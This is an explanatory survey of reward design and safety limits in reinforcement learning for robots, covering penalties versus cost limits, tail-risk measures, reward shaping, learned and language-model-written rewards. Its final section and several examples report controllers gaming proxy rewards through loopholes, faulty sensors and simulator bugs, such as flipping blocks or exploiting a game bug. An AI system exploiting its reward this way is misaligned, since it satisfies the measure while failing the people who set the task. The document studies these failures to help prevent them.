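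### Limits on expected cost

The usual alternative to penalizing unsafe behavior in the reward is to limit it, as *ECO* limits energy. Each time step has a safety cost, such as 1 if the robot is in a forbidden area and 0 otherwise, and the expected total per episode must stay within a threshold. A Lagrange multiplier can again enforce the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits rather than penalty weights whenever a requirement is not negotiable. A penalty weight sets how much reward offsets a given amount of harm, but the resulting level of harm becomes clear only after training. In one of their non-robotics examples, it took seven training runs to find a weight that made half of a neural network's parameters zero, while a method that used the limit directly needed one. They also point out that lowering a weight can look like routine tuning,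 whereas raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement.

Sometimes no weight gives the controller that the designer wants. Suppose there are three controllers to choose from:

| Controller | Return | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 50 |
| Medium | 60 | 25 |
| Slow | 40 | 0 |

With a penalty of $w$ per violation, the medium controller beats the fast one only if $w$ is above 1.6 and beats the slow one only if $w$ is below 0.8, so no value of $w$ makes it the best of the three. With a limit of 25 violations instead, it is the best.

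Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, shows how much reward agents lose in practice when they must stay within a safety limit. In its velocity tasks, MuJoCo robots such as HalfCheetah earn reward for moving forward and incur a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without entering hazard zones or touching fragile objects. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary PPO, which ignores the cost, with a version that uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a limit of 25 on the total cost per episode.

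| Task | Return kept | Cost without limit | Cost with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 44% | 919 | 0 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 72% | 961 | 19 |
| Car, reaching goals | 43% | 60 | 10 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 1% | 402 | 12 |
| Point robot, pressing buttons | 22% | 152 | 33 |

Across the six velocity tasks, the speed limit reduced constraint cost by 98% and return by 45%. Much of that lost return was unavoidable because the reward increases with speed, which the limit caps. Without the constraint, HalfCheetah exceeded the limit on more than 90% of steps.

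Results on navigation were much less consistent. The version with a limit kept its average cost within 25 on 14 of the 20 tasks, but on six of those 14 it earned less than a tenth of PPO's return. A robot can stay within the limit by hardly attempting its task.

### Safe on average, unsafe in the worst cases

A limit on expected cost does not control how the cost is spread over episodes. In the earlier example, a controller that chose between the fast and slow behaviour by coin toss before each episode would average 25 violations and a return of 70. It would meet the limit and beat the medium controller, even though half of its episodes would have 50 violations.

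Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, measures the bad episodes directly. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For 100 test episodes in order of cost, from $C_{(1)}$ to $C_{(100)}$, the average for the worst tenth is

$$\text{CVaR}_{0.1} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100} C_{(i)}.$$

The table compares three controllers with the same average cost. The second comes from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026).

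| Cost in 100 episodes | Average | Episodes above 25 | Average of worst 10 | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in every episode | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 in ten, 0 in the rest | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 in one, 0 in the rest | 10 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

All three meet an average limit of 25, but only the first also keeps its worst tenth below 25. The third has the worst single outcome, yet its CVaR is no higher than the second's. A designer who worries about very rare events therefore has to choose a fraction smaller than a tenth.

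Another option is to limit the probability of exceeding a given cost, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does. That would favour the third controller over the second, because only one of its episodes is above 25. The method estimates the probability from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, using Cantelli's inequality:

$$P(C \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}.$$

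For the second controller, $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 30$, so the bound on the chance of reaching 25 is 80%, although the true chance is 10%. A method that uses this bound might therefore reject controllers that are safe enough.

Rare costs are difficult to estimate during training. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that learning signals based on the worst fraction of sampled episodes get noisier as that fraction gets smaller. Some methods avoid this by assuming that costs follow a bell curve, but *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) warns that the assumption can fail when extreme costs are common or the costs form separate clusters. For the second controller, a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the actual costs gives an average of about 63 for the worst tenth of episodes, while the true average is 100.

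Tetteh and Fleming used Safety-Gymnasium to measure how far costs in the worst episodes exceed a limit on average cost. They trained controllers with five standard algorithms that limit average cost and tested each controller for 100 episodes. On three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit of 25. Many of these controllers also exceeded the limit on average. The average was most clearly misleading for a sixth algorithm, OQ-SAC, on a box-pushing task. Its average cost was 20, within the limit, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 204.

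Average costs also vary between studies. On the simplest of these tasks, TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 47 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests and about 23 in Ji and colleagues' tests. Differences in code, training and testing can evidently determine whether the same method stays within the cost limit.

Targeting the worst episodes did not solve the navigation problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods on the same simple task, including two that used CVaR in training. As the methods penalised cost more heavily, return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

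The worst episodes were much easier to control in the velocity tasks. OQ-SAC, which combines a CVaR penalty with extra exploration, trained HalfCheetah controllers that averaged a return of 2,868 and never broke the speed limit in testing. PPO with an ordinary limit averaged 3,146, about 10% more, but broke the speed limit on 548 steps per episode.

However, a version of OQ-SAC that penalised average cost instead of CVaR was just as safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. SAC with a limit on average cost also became safe on HalfCheetah when Tetteh and Fleming lowered the limit from 25 to 10. Its return was 1,693, but this result comes from a single training run per setting.

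Their explanation is that a runner can collect plenty of reward at a legal speed in almost every episode, whereas hazards in a navigation task may lie on the way to the goal. The data fit this idea but don't establish it, because no method controlled the worst episodes in any task other than the velocity tasks. A controller can also keep most episodes safe and still do badly in the worst ones. With two hazards on the map, one controller kept within the limit in 94% of episodes, but its worst tenth still averaged 116, and it earned almost no reward.

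Even these tests are likely to miss the rarest accidents. If a robot has a serious accident in one of every 1,000 episodes on average, a 100-episode test has about a 90% chance of recording none.

### Safety during training

A controller that is safe after training may have had thousands of accidents while learning. Those accidents are harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot can damage itself or hurt someone, so its designer also needs to limit accidents during training.

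In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) counted both kinds of accident in simulated driving. A collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation had a cost of 10, and the limit was 0.01, or about one such event in 1,000 trips. The table gives results for overtaking on a two-lane highway. A timeout means the car failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds.

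| Method | Crashes and road departures in training | Collisions in 2,000 tests | Timeouts in 2,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a limit | 3,697 | 331 | 0 |
| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |

CAL, ORAC and COX-Q all build on SAC. CAL deliberately errs towards overestimating the cost of actions. ORAC also explores actions that might bring more reward or less cost. COX-Q, Li and colleagues' method, restricts that exploration where the expected cost is too high.

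CAL had the fewest accidents in training but almost twice as many collisions as COX-Q in testing. At an intersection and a T-junction, CAL was also safer than COX-Q during training but had more collisions afterwards. Choosing a method by its training record could therefore lead to a worse finished controller, while choosing by test results could lead to more accidents during training.

The navigation problem recurs in another form in overtaking, where collision counts alone don't show the difference between ORAC and COX-Q. ORAC had the fewest collisions but failed to arrive in time on 44% of trips. COX-Q had almost as few collisions and no timeouts, so most of ORAC's caution did not reduce collisions.

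On the overtaking task, no method came near the limit of one event per 1,000 trips. COX-Q collided on 5% of trips. Li and colleagues partly blame the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. At the intersection, COX-Q's collision rate was 0.6%. Each method had only one training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Learning on physical robots is still harder to make safe. According to *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), no method had yet guaranteed near-zero violations while a legged robot was learning. The paper describes a six-legged robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes from a reward for speed alone and never fell, but attributes this to the stability of six legs. A four-legged robot learned in a similar time with a separate controller that got it back up after falls. The paper's own method strengthens the penalties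 as the robot approaches a limit and reduces the weight on its main goal.

### Choosing between a penalty and a limit

A penalty makes the trade-off explicit, provided that someone works out what it implies. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at 11.6 million dollars. If a kilometre of travel is worth 50 cents, a reward with these values favours driving as long as deaths occur less than once per 23 million kilometres. People may well reject that threshold, but they can see which values produced it and dispute them.

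A penalty also keeps rewarding improvement, while a limit, such as *ECO*'s limit on energy, gives no reward for further improvement once the controller is within it. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties are often better for preferences that can be traded off.

Limits suit harms that nobody wants to weigh against reward, or harms for which a regulator has already set a standard. But the designer still has to choose a threshold, and an arbitrary threshold is no better justified than an arbitrary penalty weight. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the threshold to zero in its Safety-Gymnasium tests. Zero is easy to defend in principle, but the navigation results suggest that a strict limit may produce a robot that does very little.

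The point at which the safety signal begins also matters. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) observes that many methods for legged robots give no signal until the robot has broken a limit. The paper instead uses a penalty that rises as the robot approaches the limit, so the controller can learn to back away in time.

A limit is also only as good as the cost signal it applies to. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) argues that reward shaping is not enough to make a car safe, and limits a safety cost instead. It calculates that cost from a learned estimate of which situations are safe. If the estimate is wrong, the car can stay within the limit and still be in danger.

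Even a simple count can be a poor proxy for harm. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost for each time step it spends in a hazard zone, so crossing the zone twice as fast halves the total cost. If the zone represented a crowded pavement, the faster crossing would probably be more dangerous.

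## How are reward functions designed, and what can each method miss?

Designers of legged robots usually deal with omitted objectives by adding terms to the reward. The *Rewards* page in the documentation for mjlab, a current robot-learning library, describes the standard form, in which each term produces one number per time step and the total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. Engineers then train a controller, watch it and adjust the terms. Other methods infer the reward from human judgements or recorded motions, or have a language model write it. All of these methods depend on some source of information about what people want, and the reward will omit any objective missing from that source.

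### A reward with 23 terms

*Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) uses a single reward function for 50 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Each robot must follow commands for speed and turning rate. The table groups the reward function's 23 terms by purpose. The last column is an interpretation of the formulas, not the researchers' own account.

| Purpose | Terms, with weights | Behaviour that a reward for speed leaves open |
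|---|---|---|
| Following the command | Speed (2), turning rate (1) | |
| Staying up | Two survival bonuses (0.05 each) | Falling after a fast start |
| Steady torso | Height (30), tilt (10), vertical speed (2), tilting rate (0.05), acceleration (0.0001) | Crouching, leaning, bobbing |
| Joint posture and limits | Position limits (40), distance from the standing pose (20), speed limits (5), self-collision (2) | Twisted joints, legs that hit each other |
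| Effort | Torque, positive power and joint speed (0.0004 each), joint acceleration (0.000005) | Battery drain, heat, wear |
| Smooth commands | Change between steps (3), change in that change (0.1) | Rapid switching |
| Feet | Short steps (3), left and right feet both in the air (1), downward speed (0.2), slipping (0.1) | Tapping, hopping, stamping, skidding |

Only two of the 23 reward terms describe the task. Most of the others address faults covered in earlier sections. For example, the penalty on distance from the standing pose would have kept the waist of Bora's humanoid away from its limit.

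A term can be present and still have little influence. Following the command perfectly earns 3 points per step. If every joint of a Unitree Go2 exerts 10 newton-metres, the torque penalty is 0.04, the same as the loss from a speed error of 0.07 metres per second. According to the formula that Ségas and colleagues fitted to the Go2, that much torque would heat the motors at nearly 600 watts. (Bohlinger and Peters multiply every weight by the length of a time step, which does not affect these comparisons.)

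Added terms can also penalise good behaviour. The penalty for having left and right feet in the air together discourages hopping, but it would also reduce the reward for the bouncing gait that Fu and colleagues found to be the most energy-efficient at high speed. The reduction would be about half a point per step, because that gait has all four feet off the ground about half the time.

The penalties start at zero and grow as the robots improve, much like the smoothness penalty of Ahn and colleagues. Whenever the penalties exceed the rewards, the code replaces the negative total with zero. This probably keeps the controller from learning to end episodes early to escape negative rewards, as Irpan's room-navigating agent did. But it also means that once the total reaches zero, worse posture doesn't lower the reward any further. At full strength, the posture penalty alone cancels the entire reward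 for following commands once the joints are typically 0.4 radians from the standing pose. Beyond that point, only a survival bonus of 0.05 remains, which doesn't depend on posture.

None of the 23 terms measures noise, motor temperature or the distance to a person. A term can also measure less than its name suggests. For example, mjlab's "electrical power cost" adds up only positive mechanical power, so it misses the current needed to hold a load still.

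### Shaping that leaves the best controller unchanged

Designers add some reward terms only to guide learning, and these shaping terms can change which controller is best. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), on the classic paper about this problem, gives the example of a bicycle on a short row of positions leading to a goal. Each ordinary move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A forward move now earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so riding forward and back gains 1 point each time. Without discounting, a bicycle that does this for long enough earns more than one that reaches the goal.

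In a 1998 study, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. They reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to every state, and adds

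$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted total of these additions is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The terms in between cancel, because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The controller does not affect its starting state, so shaping changes every controller's expected return by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

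In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each position forward, a forward move still earns 2 points, but a backward move now loses 4. Riding forward and back therefore loses 2 points, the same as without shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of shaping reward may change the best controller unless the designer knows more about the environment. The condition on endings matters for walking robots because, if episodes end in falls and the potential there isn't zero, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on when and how the robot falls.

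The guarantee does not cover learning speed. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), how much shaping helps depends on the learner's initial estimates of future reward, and adding a constant to the potential can make shaping more effective.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, tested potential-based rewards on a simulated humanoid learning to run. They compared a basic reward, the same reward with added terms for upright posture, height and leg position, and a version with those added terms in potential form. Over ten runs each, all three reached similar returns on the basic reward, and the potential form learned only slightly faster. Its main advantage was that its weights needed much less careful tuning.

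With the basic reward alone, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. That is surprising for the potential form, which in theory does not change which policy is optimal. One reason may be that the researchers left $\gamma$ out of the shaping formula to make training more stable, but still discounted returns by 0.99. The shaping terms then don't fully cancel, and the remainder is equivalent to an ordinary reward of $0.01\,\Phi(s)$ per step. That reward is very small, so the shaping probably worked mainly by guiding the search for a policy. Jeon and colleagues suggest that turned-in legs help the robot stay up early in training and that the gait then persists, which would make it a poor local optimum, like that of Irpan's runner on its back.

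Potential-based shaping is useful for guiding learning, but it is unsuitable for adding an omitted objective because it is designed to preserve the ranking of controllers. A designer who wants upright posture for its own sake has to include it in the reward directly.

### How experts choose the numbers

Most designers choose reward terms and weights by trial and error. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way.

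They then watched 30 people with research experience or advanced training in the field design a reward for a small test problem. An agent moves around a 4-by-4 grid (6-by-6 for the first 12 participants) with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

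Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task, meaning that the best controller under their reward was worse at avoiding hunger than the best possible one. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best controller under this reward stays at the water and drinks forever, even though the values seem to rank the four situations sensibly. It collects 0.3 at every step, whereas an agent that looks for food risks becoming thirsty far from the water and receiving −1 at each step on the way back.

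Most participants (83%) reasoned by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Designers could overlook accumulation in the same way when setting Humanoid's survival bonus.

The share of valid rewards also depended on the layout. It was 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners and 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the easier layout would have missed many of the faults.

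Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward works well with one algorithm or group of settings but badly with others. They examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test did not use the participants' own algorithms, so it does not show that they chose badly for their own set-ups.

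A larger experiment without participants supports the same conclusion. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed the task after training on them. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07.

It would be a mistake to apply these percentages to robots. The participants had an hour and a toy problem, while a robotics team may spend months on a reward and can see when the robot moves oddly. But the team has perhaps 23 weights to choose instead of four numbers. Booth and colleagues could also check each reward by calculating the best controller for it, which nobody can do for a walking robot. The habit of scoring moments instead of totals probably does carry over, as does the risk that a reward tuned with PPO will work poorly with SAC.

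### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers often make mistakes, a robot might do better not to take the reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Its example is a robot whose designer, Alice, wants it to reach a target quickly while keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. Her test environments contain no lava, so her reward omits it, but the robot encounters lava in the real world.

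The method assumes that Alice's reward leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain that the robot crosses. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights that Alice wrote, $w^*$ for the true ones and $\tilde\phi$ for the average features of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The probability that Alice would write $\tilde w$ is then

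$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big),$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more trust in Alice's skill. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible set of true weights. Since the training environment had no lava, a reward that penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The weight on lava therefore remains uncertain.

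The last step is to plan cautiously. Suppose each move scores −1, and the robot can take a direct route of 5 moves that crosses two squares of lava or a detour of 9 moves. Taken literally, Alice's reward favours the direct route, which scores −5 against the detour's −9. Now suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely as the true weight on lava. The direct route still scores −5 on average, so uncertainty alone does not change the decision. But the direct route scores −25 in the worst case, so a robot that compares worst cases takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other forms of caution, such as comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

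In simulated grids, a robot using inverse reward design avoided lava that a robot following the reward literally crossed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also designed harder tests in which the reward's designer had not built a lava detector and the robot had to work from raw observations.

The method is much less suited to omissions that already do harm during training. Its calculation is roughly equivalent to treating the trained robot's behaviour as a demonstration of what Alice wants. If HalfCheetah's designer forgets about wear on the gears, the runner wears them out in every training episode, and under the method this counts as evidence that the designer doesn't mind. The study by Booth and colleagues gives the method mixed support. Many participants' rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones, which is the situation the method is for, but 17% of participants wrote rewards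 that failed even in the easy layouts.

The method also assumes we know which rewards the designer could have written and how the robot would behave under each, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. In continuous control, finding out how a robot behaves under even one reward takes a full training run.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often recognise good walking without being able to write a formula for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater watches two short clips of the robot and chooses the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, $\hat R$, such that

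$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\hat R(A)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}.$$

For example, if clip A scores one point more than clip B, the network predicts that the rater will choose A 73% of the time. The controller then trains with the network's output as its reward, the rater compares new clips, and the cycle repeats.

Learning a reward function from human comparisons takes more than 700 of them for a simple behaviour such as walking forward, according to *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system clusters clips by similar behaviour and lets the rater compare whole groups. In a simulation study on six robot tasks, it led to final returns 69% higher than comparing pairs did. In a separate test, experts gave 87% more preferences with the system.

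More preferences do not help if the rater can't see what matters. A video shows a stumble, but not a motor at 85 °C or the force of a gripper on someone's arm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which mainly compares reward-writing methods, includes a small test of how well people judge robots from video. Two of the researchers rated how much of its task each trained controller had completed. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like press buttons. The correlation was 0.36 on Assistax, where robots help with care tasks, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where humanoids walk, crawl and handle objects.

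The researchers' explanation is that contact force and forward speed are hard to see. The benchmark scores may also be part of the cause, since some of them have serious gaps. The raters also agreed less on whether a movement looked natural (0.54) than on whether the robot had done the task (0.83), so a reward learned from one person's idea of natural movement might not suit another.

A language model can replace the rater. In *MAPL* (2026), a language model compares pairs of robot movements on several objectives separately, and a scoring model learns from its answers. The reward is the change in score from one step to the next, as in potential-based shaping. Separate comparisons should make it less likely that one objective masks another, but someone still has to choose the objectives.

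### Copying a motion or another controller

A designer who rewards a robot for matching a recording of a dog's movements doesn't need separate reward terms for step length, foot height and posture. The reward may depend on how closely the robot matches the recording at each moment. In another method, called adversarial motion priors, a second neural network learns to tell the robot's movements from the recorded ones, and the robot gets a higher reward the harder they are to tell apart.

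Recordings of this kind usually show positions but not forces, so a robot could copy a walk closely and still overheat. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a controller can fit the reference at the expense of the task.

In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) train a learner to copy a controller without rewarding resemblance. They run a model-predictive controller in the simulator, score its recorded movements with the ordinary task reward, and add them to the stored experience from which SAC or a similar algorithm, TD3, learns. The learner still chooses its own actions, but a quarter of its stored experience comes from the controller, which already moves the robot well.

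In one experiment, the reward for a simulated two-legged walker depended only on the speed of its torso. Ordinary training produced a walker that moved with the top of its torso on the ground. When a quarter of the experience came from another controller, the walker was upright in all five runs with each algorithm. Shares of half or more did not produce regular gaits.

The scooting and walking controllers earned similar returns, so a designer who chose between them by return could easily end up with the scooting one.

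On a simulated Go2 quadruped, training with a two-term reward normally made the legs vibrate. With the added experience, the robot trotted in all five runs. At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, its speed was typically off by 0.067 metres per second, compared with 0.091 for a reward with 21 hand-tuned terms and 0.071 for adversarial motion priors. It also used less torque than with either alternative. On the physical robot, the two-term reward with added experience and the 21-term reward both produced a stable gait, but the robot trained with 21 terms put its feet down hard. The robot trained with adversarial motion priors shuffled its feet.

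As Xing and colleagues acknowledge, the description of good behaviour moves from the 19 missing terms to the cost function of the model-predictive controller, which had its own terms for energy. They spent less than half a day setting up that controller for each experiment, so the move may well save work. But if the cost function leaves out motor temperature, nothing else in the method adds it.

### Rewards written by language models

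Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models for the trial and error of designing rewards. Eureka, an influential early system, gave a model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and had it write reward functions as short programs. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

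In the usual procedure, a language model writes several candidate rewards. The system discards those with errors, trains a controller on each of the rest and scores the controllers. It then keeps the best reward and asks the model to improve it. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, eight rewards produced controllers with success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* expresses the aim of the search as

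$$\max_R\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the controller that training produces from reward $R$, and $F$ is the score that the designers of the search give it. In many systems, including Eureka, $F$ is the benchmark's own score. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search as a tree, even instructs the model that a new reward "should have a higher task score". If $F$ leaves out energy, the search has no reason to prefer a reward with an energy term, unless saving energy happens to raise the score. The model may include such a term from general knowledge, but a later round can drop it at no cost to $F$.

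In that comparison, two methods that the researchers built from simple parts, ERA-S and ERA-U, ranked first and second across 21 tasks, ahead of all six published methods. ERA-S selects rewards using the formula that comes with the benchmark. ERA-U never uses that formula and relies on a model that evaluates images and measurements of the robot.

High scores often came with unwanted behaviour. On HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple hand-written controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the fault lay at least partly in the benchmark's formula, which the reward-writing systems had only followed. In an Assistax task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's simulated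 arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

Replacing the benchmark's formula with a visual judge exchanges one set of omissions for another. RDA, an earlier system whose judge received only images, performed less consistently on Assistax and HumanoidBench than on simpler tasks. The researchers recommend giving the judge whatever measurements the task depends on, such as speed. For the itching patient, that would be contact force, which someone would first have to identify as relevant.

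Results on walking robots are promising but also depend on the choice of measure. *E-SDS* (2025) gave a language model statistics about the terrain, and the resulting rewards cut a simulated humanoid's speed-tracking error by 52% to 83% compared with a hand-designed reward. The robot learned to walk down stairs, which it did not learn with the alternatives, and the whole process took less than two hours. However, a lower tracking error is only weak evidence about battery life or wear.

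Language models can also inherit omissions from people. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), a coding agent that improved a four-legged robot's controller took its reward terms from published code and adjusted them, so anything the earlier engineers had overlooked could easily remain missing.

A reward can also fail because it includes too much. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) describes a Humanoid reward that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and that failed to produce walking. Leaving out its penalties, it was

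$$3.5\tanh(v)\,q_{\text{up}}\,q_{\text{head}} + q_{\text{up}} + 0.8\,q_{\text{head}} + 0.5\,q_{\text{height}},$$

where $v$ is forward speed and the $q$ terms measure upright posture, heading and height. Suppose each $q$ runs from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 points per step. A beginner that stumbles forward at 0.3 metres per second, with each $q$ at 0.6, earns about 1.75, and the penalties for hopping, sinking and falling reduce that further. If the speed term did not depend on posture, the beginner would earn 2.4 before penalties, slightly more than for standing still. The paper's own successful reward kept forward speed as a separate term.

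## How do controllers exploit a reward, and what limits the damage?

A controller can exploit a reward through a loophole in the quantity rewarded, a faulty sensor or an error in the simulator. In the best-studied cases, the proxy reward works well until training finds an unusual behaviour that scores higher. One remedy keeps the new controller close to a reference policy, a controller whose behaviour is already acceptable. Other methods stop training early, prepare for the worst case, repair the reward using human judgements or discard suspicious experience. All of these methods need information that the proxy doesn't provide and the designer may not have.

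### Loopholes, sensors and simulators

A reward has a loophole when the rewarded quantity can rise without the robot doing the task, even though the sensors and simulator work correctly. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should stack blocks and earns reward for the height of a block's bottom face. The robot can flip the block over instead, which raises the bottom face as much as placing the block on another of the same size.

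To study faulty sensors, Opryshko and colleagues deliberately added flaws to standard robot tests. In HalfCheetah, they added a bonus that simulates a speed sensor misreading when it is too close to the ground. The bonus applies when the runner moves faster than 6 metres per second with its front tip below a height of −0.23, and it adds one point for each millimetre the tip is below zero. If the heights are in metres, the bonus is at least 230 points per step, while running at that speed earns about 6. In Ant, the bonus simulates a motion sensor overloaded by hard footfalls. It is ten times the contact force, or at least 4,000 points per step.

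A third test, Reacher, has a robotic arm that loses points for its distance from a target and for effort. The researchers added a hidden button that gives a one-time bonus of 50 points if the tip of the arm stays in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary training found the button whenever a target happened to appear in that region. These flaws are artificial, so the tests show how training responds to a flaw but not how often real sensors have one.

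Errors in the simulator can have the same effect. In a 2020 article, DeepMind researchers describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Pan and colleagues found another example in Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. They rewarded agents for surviving without shooting. Some agents collected this reward without flying anywhere by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on.

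Testing on a physical robot helps only with exploits that depend on a simulator error. These will usually stop working, and the robot will visibly fail. But a flipped block earns its reward on a real table too, and a faulty sensor on a real robot would still produce high scores.

### Nine faulty rewards

Before Pan and colleagues published their study in 2022, there had been little systematic work on when controllers exploit rewards. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated problems: road traffic, pandemic policy, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes. Only the traffic and insulin problems have continuous actions. The researchers trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

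| Problem | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No | |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty on harm to health | No | |
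| Pandemic | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too small a penalty on jerky movement | No | |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of points | No | |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, a change Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. With average speed as the proxy, the controlled cars merged under smaller networks, and only under larger ones did they wait on the ramp, which kept the main road fast. Tests on the smaller networks alone would have given little warning of this.

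The change in the pandemic controllers was less obviously bad. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also penalized political unpopularity, and strict rules are unpopular when few people are visibly ill.

In the insulin problem, whether the larger networks did harm depends on whose objective counts as the true one. The proxy was a medical measure of the risk from dangerous blood sugar levels. The true objective was to minimise the expected treatment cost for a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues put an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, or three and a half months' supply for someone who takes 40 units a day.

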